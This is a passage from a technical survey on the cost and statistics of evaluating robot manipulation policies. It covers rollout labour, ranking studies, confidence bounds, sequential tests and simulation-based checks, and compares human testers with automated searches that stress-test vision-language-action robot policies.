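| Reset | 1.5 min | 2.0 min × 2 people | 4.0 min |
| Scoring | 0.4 min | 1.0 min × 1 person | 1.0 min |
| Share of repairs | 0.2 min | 0.4 min × 2 people | 0.8 min |
| Total | 3.0 min | | 9.0 min |

At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the nominal rollout costs $1.50 and the perturbed one $4.50. The second person accounts for 4 of the perturbed rollout's 9 minutes of labor, more than any other change. Resetting takes longer than running the policy, so a faster way to put the mug back would save more than a shorter time limit.

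Hardware can be cheap by comparison. Zhou and colleagues used an arm that costs less than $3,500. If it lasted 5,000 rollouts, it would add less than 70 cents to the cost of each. A tester who twists against the arm or pulls things out of its gripper will probably shorten its life.

These costs explain why researchers test mostly in simulation. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora et al., 2026) compared 89 policies using 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 physical ones.

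### RoboColosseum's 5,699 comparisons

For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators and collected 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites in 41 days. The sites included offices and food courts in Singapore, homes in Malaysia and factories in China. They tested eight systems on a cheap single arm (SO-101), a research arm (Franka), a two-armed robot (YAM) and a humanoid (Unitree G1).

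In the main part of the study, the Open Track, evaluators compared pairs of anonymous systems on tasks they chose themselves, as in *RoboArena*. They also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

Success was rare on all but the easier tasks. Systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, but only 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10. MolmoAct2 was the strongest VLA in all six task categories, yet its success rate was only 6% to 13%, depending on the category. General-purpose models made more progress than VLAs in 394 of 901 comparisons, less in 265, and the same in the rest. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than its VLA opponents and GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

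Low success rates make both policy comparisons and adversarial tests inefficient. If one policy succeeds 10% of the time and another 5%, and their outcomes are independent, exactly one succeeds in only 14% of paired trials. The rest provide no evidence about which is better unless the evaluator records partial progress. A tester who wants to interfere with 40 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded needs about 308 rollouts of a policy with a 13% success rate.

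In the Fine-tune Track, which included the mug task described earlier, the best VLA for each robot averaged 82.4% success on the SO-101, 84.0% on the Franka and 93.6% on the YAM. All 625 rollouts on the humanoid failed. An adversarial test of fine-tuned policies on the first three robots would therefore waste far fewer rollouts, but the results would apply only to tasks with recorded demonstrations.

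The rankings also changed between the two tracks. Among the VLAs, π0.5 came last on the Franka in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning. A team cannot safely use a leaderboard based on different conditions to choose which policy to stress-test.

### Do different sites agree?

Nguyen and colleagues ranked the systems with a model in which the probability that policy $p$ completes task $t$ is

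$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t),$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's ability and $\beta_t$ the task's difficulty. The evaluator's rating provides a first estimate of the difficulty, which the results then adjust. If both policies fail, for example, the task was probably hard.

The ranking was checked by repeatedly splitting the sites at random into two halves and ranking the systems separately in each. On the Franka and the YAM, the two halves put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. On the SO-101, the halves agreed on only 59% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The SO-101 ranking therefore depends heavily on which sites took part.

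Choosing the pairs actively reduced the number of trials. The program favoured pairs whose next comparison would reduce uncertainty most, giving pair $a$ a probability of selection

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the pair's estimated variance and $n_a$ the number of comparisons so far. With equal variances, a pair with 10 comparisons is about 30 times as likely to come up next as a pair with 100.

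This method reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform sampling needed roughly 1,000. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so 90% agreement leaves about three pairs in the wrong order. At two rollouts per comparison and 2.4 minutes per rollout, running 500 fewer comparisons saves about 40 hours of labour.

Agreement with the full ranking is a weak test of whether that ranking is right, because the smaller samples come from the same data. Random samples needed about 4,755 comparisons, 83% of the total, to reach 95% agreement. The split between sites is a better check because the two halves share no trials.

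### A floor on daily throughput

The Open Track involved $2 \times 5{,}699 = 11{,}398$ rollouts. The Fine-tune Track planned 2,500 and lost 40 to safety stops, which leaves 2,460. If 30 operators had worked on all 41 days, each would have averaged

$$\frac{11{,}398 + 2{,}460}{30 \times 41} = \frac{13{,}858}{1{,}230} \approx 11 \text{ rollouts a day}.$$

This figure is a lower bound because there were at most 30 operators and most people take days off. It rises to about 15 with 30 working days, and to about 31 if the number of operators also averaged 15. The calculation assumes that the hired operators ran every rollout, which may not be true.

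Eleven rollouts would take less than half an hour at OpenVLA's pace, but operators in *RoboColosseum* also had to invent tasks, set up scenes and perhaps move robots between sites. The general-purpose models were slow too, since each could make up to 30 calls to a remote server per trial. A team with one fixed station should manage many more rollouts. At four minutes of robot time per perturbed rollout, six hours of testing would yield 90 rollouts.

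None of these rollouts measured human interference. The only physical intervention that Nguyen and colleagues describe in the appendix is the evaluator's safety stop. They tell the general-purpose models in the prompt that an operator may send feedback during a run, but they present this feedback as trusted guidance rather than as an adversarial command.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot survives $n$ perturbed trials without failing. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of this happening is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

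$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes 50 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is $f = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} = 5.8\%$. A policy that fails about once in 17 attempts could still pass.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
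| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, or about 45 hours of labour at nine minutes per trial. Allowing one failure raises the number to 473 trials. The team has to choose the allowance before testing starts, because extending a test after a failure weakens the statistical guarantee.

When some trials fail, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) offers a tighter lower bound on the success rate than the usual Clopper–Pearson method. Clopper–Pearson is more cautious than necessary because success counts are whole numbers. The paper's method adds a random fraction between 0 and 1 to the count, then finds the lowest success rate consistent with the total, so the bound holds with exactly the chosen confidence.

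A randomized method for computing lower confidence bounds on success rates was tested on a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup. With only non-red distractors on the table, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 64% at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in four of 50, for a lower bound of 3.5%, compared with 2.8% from Clopper–Pearson. The drawback is that two teams with the same four successes could report anything from 2.8% to 4.0%, depending on the random fraction. At this sample size, the choice of method affects the bound much less than the colour of the distractor does.

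Comparing two policies usually takes more trials than showing that one policy is reasonably good. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of trials per policy is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ sets the significance level at 5%, and $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 80% against 60%,

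$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.24)}{0.2^2} \approx 79.$$

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Labour for both policies, at 9 min per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 11 hours |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 24 hours |
| 80% and 70% | 291 | 87 hours |
| 80% and 75% | 1,091 | 327 hours |

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* used 50 rollouts per policy for each task and condition. By this formula, that is enough to reliably detect a drop from 80% to 50%, but not one from 80% to 60%.

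In adversarial tests, researchers often have to answer the harder question of whether interference hurts one policy more than another. Suppose policies A and B both succeed in 90% of nominal trials, and interference lowers A's success rate to 60% and B's to 80%. Detecting that A loses 20 points more than B takes about 114 trials for each policy in each condition, or 456 in all. Comparing only the success rates under interference would take about 158 in all, but would not show how much of the difference existed without interference.

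### Why five testers are not enough

These formulas treat every trial as independent. Trials by the same person are not, because one tester may always pull gently and another may have found a trick. If $K$ testers run $m$ trials each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials by the same tester, the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

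With five testers, 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.1,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} = \frac{100}{2.9} \approx 34.$$

Adding trials by the same people helps very little:

| Testers | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 34 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 46 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.1, five testers can never provide more than $5/0.1 = 50$ effective trials, however many they run. If the robot survived all 100 trials in the first row, failure rates up to roughly 8% could not be ruled out, compared with 3% for independent trials. The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, and teams should estimate it from their own logs, although five testers are too few to estimate it well.

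Differences between testers matter less when the goal is to compare policies and every tester tests all of them equally. A tester who pulls unusually hard then lowers every policy's score, and much of that effect cancels out in the comparison. It doesn't cancel out when the team wants to predict how often the public would make the robot fail.

### Stopping early without cheating

Sequential tests, like the one Toyota used, let a team check its results after every trial without raising the risk of wrongly declaring a winner. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, designed for small robot experiments. The team chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring a winner, such as 5%. Before testing begins, a program spreads this risk over the trials and works out which success counts would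 justify stopping after each one.

In a towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In a test of a single policy, success fell from 80% to 28% when the towel and mug were unfamiliar. STEP would have detected that drop after 8 to 13 trials per condition.

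Sequential testing saves few trials when policies have similar success rates. OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of trials at putting a carrot on a plate, and another generalist policy, Octo, in 68%. After 100 trials of each, STEP could not tell which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the test would have to allow up to 500 trials per policy if those were the true rates, and the sample-size formula above gives 491. Octo's success rate was also 9 percentage points lower when distractors were more frequent, but they could not confirm that the distractors hurt its performance.

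STEP uses only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial progress with a method called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of evidence, $X_0 = 1$, that the new policy is better. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one,

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,[\,1 + \xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\,].$$

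The stake $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most $1/20$. The team can therefore stop when the evidence reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive.

With a constant stake of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5. Eight such pairs in a row would provide enough evidence, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$. If the new policy completes three quarters of the task and the old one a quarter, the evidence is multiplied by 1.25, whereas that pair would add no evidence in a test that counts only successes. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

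Ranking many policies requires more caution because each additional pair adds another chance of error. Splitting a 5% risk equally among the 28 pairs of eight systems leaves less than 0.2% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) transfers the risk allowance of each settled pair to the pairs still undecided, and concentrates trials on policies that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than earlier methods with similar guarantees. Unlike the active selection in *RoboColosseum*, it limits the probability of ranking any pair in the wrong order.

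### Using simulation to save physical trials

Simulated rollouts are cheap but may be systematically too easy or too hard. In Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, the remedy is to run a small random sample of conditions both ways and use the difference as a correction. If $Y_i$ is the physical result and $f_i$ the simulated result for the same condition, one version of the estimate is

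$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j}_{\text{extra simulations}}.$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 40 paired conditions, it succeeds in 65% of the simulated trials and 55% of the physical ones. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated physical success rate is 60%.

Pairing physical trials with simulated ones saves effort only if the simulator usually predicts the outcome of each trial. With a true success rate of 60%, a single physical trial has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the simulator is wrong in a share $d$ of trials, equally often in each direction, each paired difference has a variance of $d$. Ignoring the small error from the simulations, 100 paired trials give the same precision as 240 unpaired ones when $d$ is 10%, but only 80 when it is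 30%. In the researchers' experiments, the method saved 20% to 25% of physical trials, and they include an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

Simulators are probably less accurate when a person interferes, because they would have to reproduce the hand, the slip of the mug and the robot's delay. A scripted slide of a rigid mug is better suited to simulation than a person tugging a towel.

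### Automatic resetting and scoring

Zhou and colleagues' *AutoEval* automates most of an evaluator's work. A vision-language model, trained on about 1,000 images of the scene, judges whether each trial succeeded. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back. If a reset repeatedly fails or the motors do not recover, the system sends a person a message.

One station ran about 850 rollouts in 24 hours with three human interventions. Assuming a minute per intervention, that is three minutes of labour instead of 16 hours. Zhou and colleagues give a lower general figure of 500 rollouts a day. Setting up a new station takes one to three hours of human effort, in which a person could run 25 to 75 rollouts at OpenVLA's pace.

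The results had an average correlation of 0.94 with human evaluations. In a detailed check of 50 trials, the system had wrongly recorded three as successes because the scene had not been reset. Results began to drift after about eight hours as the cheap arm's motors overheated, so the researchers now pause testing for 20 minutes every six hours.

*AutoEval* does not support controlled changes to distractors, lighting or camera angle, and nobody interferes with the robot during its trials. The system could still run the nominal trials overnight so that testers can spend the day on perturbed ones. A motorised slider could add a simple perturbation, but the reset policy would need demonstrations from the resulting scenes. No reset policy on a fixed arm can retrieve a mug that has rolled off the table.

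### What survives a tester who adapts

Most of these methods assume, as described earlier, that trials are independent and come from one fixed range of conditions. Vincent and colleagues note that even a sunset during testing can violate this assumption, and a tester who adapts violates it much more.

| Method | With a tester who adapts |
|---|---|
| Confidence bounds and sample-size formulas | Invalid as statements about a fixed failure rate |
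| STEP | Guarantee no longer applies |
| N-SCORE | Can support a narrower claim if both policies face the same perturbation in each pair |
| Simulation with paired physical trials | Invalid, because the tester no longer picks conditions at random |
| *AutoEval* | Still useful for nominal trials |

N-SCORE is a partial exception because it accumulates evidence through a series of bets. Testers can choose each perturbation from earlier results if they apply it identically to both policies. If the new policy is no better than the old one under any perturbation, each bet is still fair or unfavourable, whatever the tester has learned. Evidence above 20 therefore supports the claim that the new policy is better under at least some of the perturbations, but does not show that it is better on average. Even the narrower claim is invalid if the tester perturbs one policy more strongly than the other.

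All the statistical methods apply again in the fresh scripted trials that should follow a free-form session. A team could also count whole sessions instead of rollouts. For example, it could recruit 20 testers at random from a pool, give each 90 minutes with the same policy, and prevent them from sharing tricks. Each tester can adapt freely because the result is whether that person found a serious failure.

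If none of the 20 people finds a way to beat the robot, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of people in the pool who would find one in 90 minutes. With a safety operator present throughout, the sessions take 60 hours of labour. That is a lot of work for a loose bound, but the sessions measure how often a new person with time to experiment will beat the robot, which thousands of rollouts with a fixed script cannot measure.

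## Failures found by people and by automated search

An automated search can put a policy through thousands of simulated attempts without a tester or a safety operator. A person first defines what the search program may change, such as an object's shape or position. The program then measures or predicts how badly each change affects the policy, and the better methods use those results to choose what to try next. Nearly all of these methods change the scene before the robot starts, so they test for different failures than a person who pulls a mug out of the gripper. No published study seems to give people and an automated search the same policy and budget and compare what they find.

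### Deforming the object

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for object shapes that a policy cannot handle. They start with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a USB plug. A person or a vision-language model picks a few "handle" points on its surface to move and "anchor" points to hold still. The search space is the set of handle movements, with three numbers per handle, and a deformation algorithm adjusts the rest of the surface so that the object still looks plausible. The search then runs as follows:

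1. Create ten deformed versions of the object by moving the handles at random.
2. Run the policy on each version in simulation, from many starting positions.
3. Keep the versions with the lowest scores, copy them, and randomly adjust half of the handles on each copy.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.

For grasping, the score is the share of 64 attempts in which the gripper still holds the object after lifting it and shaking it sideways. A full search covers up to 100 shapes and 6,400 simulated grasps per object and takes between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card.

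To check the simulated results on hardware, Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the deformed plugs and ran 40 insertion trials with each. A robot arm succeeded in 90% of trials with the ordinary plug, 22.5% with one deformed plug, and 55% with the other. In simulation, the success rates for the two deformed plugs were 25% and 45%. In grasping trials, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials per shape.

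Further training in simulation on each bad plug raised the success rate in physical trials to 90% for one and 82.5% for the other. The search does not show why a shape causes failures, so engineers still have to work that out before they can predict which other objects the policy will fail on.

### Editing the camera image

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboART, which predicts failures without running the policy in the changed scene. People choose the changes. The experiments used twelve: three colours of lighting, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height.

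For each change, an image generator edits pictures from the robot's cameras. It makes four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate one or rejects them all. This produces 100 edited pictures per change, all showing the first moment of a rollout.

RoboART then scores how unfamiliar each picture is to the policy. The policy turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and the program measures how far that list is from the closest ones in the training data. It sets a threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures it flags as unfamiliar matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. If it flags a share $a_f$ of the pictures with change $f$, then

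$$\text{predicted success rate} = 1 - a_f.$$

Suppose a policy ordinarily succeeds 65% of the time, so the threshold flags 35 of 100 ordinary pictures. If the same threshold flags 80 of 100 pictures with blue lighting, the predicted success rate under that lighting is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies in more than 500 physical trials, with at least 20 for each combination of policy and change. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. They describe these errors as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials. If the true success rate is 50%, a rate measured in 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average, so noise could explain most of the 10-point error but not the 19-point one.

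The rankings are more useful than the exact rates. RoboART's ranking of the changes from most to least harmful had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured ranking for one policy and 0.7 for the other. It correctly predicted that a different table height would do far more damage than a person standing nearby, though a human tester could easily have guessed the opposite. The new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

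When the researchers replaced the edited pictures with real ones, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than before. Although there were far fewer real pictures, the result hints that the weak step is judging failure from unfamiliarity, and that better image editing alone would not help much. RoboART also cannot detect changes that a camera does not show, such as a heavier mug. Because it uses only the first moment, it cannot predict what happens when somebody moves the mug later.

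### Placing a hazard in the robot's path

*RedVLA*, described earlier, looks for physically unsafe behaviour during harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues first run a policy in an ordinary scene and record where its gripper travels, grasps and moves back and forth. They choose an unsafe event, such as picking up a knife, and place a suitable object in one of those areas. If the event does not happen, the program moves the object and tries again:

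$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the object's position on attempt $k$ and $\alpha$ is a step of 1 cm. The target $x^*$ is the point where the gripper came closest to the object or, for unwanted grasps, the nearest point where it closed. The score records only whether the event happened, and the program stops as soon as it does.

The search is very small, since the object can move only horizontally and ten steps of 1 cm take it at most 10 cm from where it started. Much of the unsafe behavior comes from the starting scenes, which triggered the unsafe event in 39% to 57% of single trials before any adjustment, depending on the policy. Adjusting the scenes for one policy and then testing them on all six raised the rate by about 10 percentage points on average.

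Some hazardous events require two steps in order, and the second is dangerous only because of the first. OpenVLA, the weakest of the six policies, triggered these events in 23% to 28% of trials, depending on the type of hazard, while the other five triggered them in 70% to 98%. An improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed more ordinary tasks than OpenVLA (97.1% against 76.5%) but also behaved unsafely more often (90.5% against 64.9%). As with MolmoAct2 in the RoboHarm trials, a low rate of harm may just reflect poor skills.

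For the hardware check, Zhang and colleagues ran two policies on a Franka arm in three tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl. Both policies ordinarily succeeded more than 90% of the time. When there was a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the robot grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. These results confirm that the danger is real, but they are weaker evidence that the automated search is useful, because most people asked to cause an accident would soon think of putting a knife on the carrot.

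### Testing inside a generated video

A learned video simulator predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, so a policy can act in a scene that nobody has built. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used one at Google DeepMind to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated pairs of pictures and instructions, and a language model kept only those with a hazard and an ambiguity that the robot could resolve by looking at the scene. The policy then acted for eight seconds of generated video.

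When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with a pair of scissors still inside. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with physical props and saw the same behaviour. Testers discovered the first problem without putting a real hand near the gripper, a clear advantage over the methods in earlier sections. But people had to watch and score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

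A more recent test gives reason to doubt that learned simulators find most failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with a conventional physics simulator, using the same policies and starting scenes. For 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change sharply reduced a policy's success, the learned simulators understated the drop in 400 of 420 comparisons. This is partly because a drop from 100% to 0% cannot be overstated, but the simulators also often got the direction wrong. When turning a bottle by 20° cut one policy's success from 100% to 0%, four of the seven predicted an improvement and one predicted no change.

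The seven simulators were also poor at showing where in a task each policy fails. Their results had a correlation of at most 0.10 with the physics simulator's, whereas rerunning the physics simulator gave 0.90. Google DeepMind's system, which was not among the seven, had ranked changes such as new objects and backgrounds fairly well for one policy. Still, failures in generated videos are best used to suggest what to test in physical trials, and a policy's success in them is very little reassurance that it works.

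### What people can do that a search cannot

| | Geometric Red-Teaming | RoboART | RedVLA | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Object's shape | Lighting, background, distractors, table height | Position of one hazardous object | Anything within reach |
| When it changes | Before the run | Before the run | Before the run | At any time |
| What guides the next attempt | Success rates of earlier shapes | Nothing, since people fix the list | Gripper's path in the last run | Everything the tester sees |
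| Exactly repeatable | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Yes, in simulation | No |

The second row matters most for adversarial testing. All three searches learn about a policy only between runs, if at all, whereas a person who sees the gripper hesitate can pull the mug away at that moment. This limit comes more from current methods than from automation itself. Zhang and colleagues' *LIBERO-MAX* already moves targets and inserts obstacles during simulated runs, but a script fixes each event in advance. A search could also optimise the timing and direction of a push. Adversaries trained to break a simulated grasp do act during the run, though researchers use them mainly to make the policy stronger.

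An automated search can also find failures that could never happen. Goel and colleagues address this by limiting how far the handles may move on average. Grasping success still fell by 58% in relative terms with that limit, compared with 76% without it, so even small changes in shape caused many failures. The automatic checks in *LIBERO-MAX* confirm that a changed scene is stable and visible, but not that it looks natural or that the robot can still finish the task. A human tester works with real physics and can do the task to check that it is still possible.

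Automated search tests its chosen space more thoroughly than people do, but people can test situations outside it. The 6,400 grasps of one object outnumber the 55 rollouts in the earlier example of a free-form session by more than a hundred to one. However, simulating more grasps will not show what happens when somebody closes a drawer that the robot has just opened.

A search that only maximises failure may also keep finding the same weakness. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids this by rewarding variety. The program adjusts 25 numbers that describe the objects' positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours. It sorts scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal response to the first image, then tries to find a scene for every cell in which the policy performs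 badly. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the wording of instructions.

The program runs each scene four times and scores it zero if the policy fails every time, because the researchers want some successful runs to use as training data. This makes sense for improving a policy, but it leaves an obvious gap when looking for weaknesses, since a human tester would most want to find the scenes where the robot always fails.

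Tests run by people are much less repeatable, even when the testers are not trying to make the robot fail. *RoboChallenge* (2025) had three groups of testers evaluate the same policies on two tasks. The "adaptive" testers got better results than the others, apparently because they found "sweet spots" where the policy worked well. Uninformed testers got unstable results because they hit good and bad spots by accident. Even with the same props, task and policy, measured success could range from 0% to 100%. A simulated scene can be saved and rerun exactly, although a policy that generates its movements from random noise may still act differently.

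### Cost per failure

Computing is cheap compared with labour, so most of the cost of an automated search comes from preparing it and confirming its findings. Suppose a tester and a safety operator find three failure modes in a 90-minute session. At the $30 hourly wage assumed earlier, each failure mode costs $30 to find. Confirming each one in ten more trials with interference, at $4.50 per trial, adds $45, for a total of $75 per failure mode.

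Suppose a search spends $2 on computing for each failure mode, and ten ordinary trials to confirm it cost another $15. The total of $17 is $58 less than the human tester's. But Majumdar and colleagues note that building an accurate simulator of a new setting can take months. One month of work, or 160 hours at the same wage, costs $4,800, so the search becomes cheaper only after

$$\frac{4{,}800}{75 - 17} \approx 83 \text{ failure modes}.$$

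These figures are invented, and an engineer who can build simulators will cost more than $30 an hour. A team that already has a good simulator should run the automated search first, because it is cheaper from the first failure. A team with a new robot and only one afternoon for testing should start with a human tester.

Image editing avoids the need to build a simulator. An automated station such as *AutoEval* could also reduce the work of confirming failures, but its handling of collisions would need to change. Zhou and colleagues rerun any trial in which the arm's motors fail after a collision and exclude the original from the results. A search for failures should keep the original trial, because a collision that disables the arm is a finding.

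### The one comparison on the same policies

Goel and colleagues compared handle points chosen by GPT-4o, a vision-language model, with points chosen by hand, using the same search to deform the object in both cases. The table gives the largest relative drop in each policy's score, so a fall from 80% to 20% would count as a 75% drop.

| Task | Points chosen by the model | Points chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
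| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% |
| Inserting a plug, policy sees its 3D shape | 78% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug, policy receives only positions | 67% | 74% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% |

The model did better on two tasks and the manual choice did better on the other two. Goel and colleagues suggest that in grasping, the model identified important contact areas that people may overlook. A simpler explanation is that the manual points were poorly chosen. In a separate test on the same 22 objects, points drawn at random from a list of candidates produced a drop of 68%, which is also larger than the drop from the manual points.

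On the other three tasks, the model's points changed the object's shape more than the manually chosen points did, according to the researchers' measure of complexity. The model's advantage on one version of the plug task may therefore be partly due to stronger deformation. The model also had trouble with USB connectors, and the researchers suggest choosing points by hand for such parts.

This comparison of people and automation covers only one early decision in an otherwise automatic search, and nobody watched the robot or interfered with it. It doesn't show whether a person given a mug and 90 minutes would find more failures than a program. The drawer result does suggest that knowing how a mechanism works can be more useful than a general-purpose model's guess, although GPT-4o is now old and a current model might choose better.

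### Estimating what both miss

If people and an automated search test the same policy, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose people find 30 failure modes, a search finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The search found 12 of the people's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failure modes that exist, then its 40 are 40% of the total:

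$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 40}{12} = 100.$$

Together they found $30 + 40 - 12 = 58$, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. The estimate is imprecise even if the method's assumptions hold, because only 12 findings were shared. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that every failure mode is equally easy to find, or at least that those easy for people to find are no easier than average for the search. This is probably false, because both will tend to find the obvious ones. The next table shows a policy with 150 failure modes that produces the same totals, even though people and the search work independently within each row.

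| | Number that exist | Found by people | Found by search | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 20 | 12 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Hard to find | 130 | 18 | 26 | 3.6 |
| All | 150 | 30 | 40 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, but 92 failure modes remain undiscovered, more than twice as many as estimated. Failures that are easy to find inflate the overlap between the two lists, which makes both look more complete than they are.

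Differences in what the testers and the search can change push the estimate the other way. Suppose 20 of the search's 40 findings involve deformed shapes that no tester had, and 10 of the testers' 30 involve pulling objects from the gripper, which the search could not do. Each side then has 20 findings that the other could also have made, and 12 of these match. The estimated total of failures that both could find is $20 \times 20 / 12 \approx 33$, of which they have found 28. That would be encouraging for those failures, but the estimate doesn't cover how many odd shapes or interrupted grasps would still make the robot fail. The formula should be used only for perturbations that both sides could apply.

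All these counts also depend on what counts as one failure mode. In this invented example, the same set of failed trials produces three very different estimates:

| How failures are grouped | People | Search | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By result, such as "dropped the object" | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| By cause | 30 | 40 | 12 | 100 |
| By cause, object and position | 70 | 120 | 7 | 1,200 |

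Finer groups make matches rarer, and if every trial formed its own group, there would be no matches and no estimate. Cell size similarly affects how many failures Zhao and colleagues' search can report. Their grid has 100 × 100 cells, so the search could report up to 10,000 different bad scenes, while a 10 × 10 grid would limit it to 100. A policy may still fail for the same reason in two scenes from different cells.

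### A fair comparison

A fair study would test one fixed version of a policy and give people and the search equal budgets, counting wages, computing and the time needed to build the simulator. It should report results with and without counting that time, because some teams will already have a simulator. It should use several testers and several runs of the search so that one lucky tester can't decide the outcome. Both sides should spend part of their budget on a shared list of permitted changes, so that the overlap in the failures they find is meaningful, and the rest on whatever they do best.

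Every finding then needs new physical trials to confirm it. Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time when nobody interferes, and the study accepts a finding only if the policy fails at least four of ten new trials. A scene no harder than usual would meet this threshold about 1% of the time, and one where the policy fails 60% of the time would meet it about 95% of the time. Confirming all 70 findings in the example would take 700 trials. That is 35 hours of labour if no trial needs a person to interfere and 105 hours if every trial does, so the study has to budget for confirmation from the start.

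At least two people who do not know where each finding came from should independently sort the confirmed failures into groups. Hiding the source is difficult because a hand in the video suggests a human tester and a strangely bent plug suggests automated search. To remove such clues, one operator could restage all the findings and describe them in a standard form that lists the object, the change, its timing and what the arm did next. In *WorldFailBench*, two experts agreed on 92% of labels for the type and stage of a failure, but there were only two main types. Agreement on dozens of causes would probably be lower, so the study should publish its results under both a coarse and a fine grouping.

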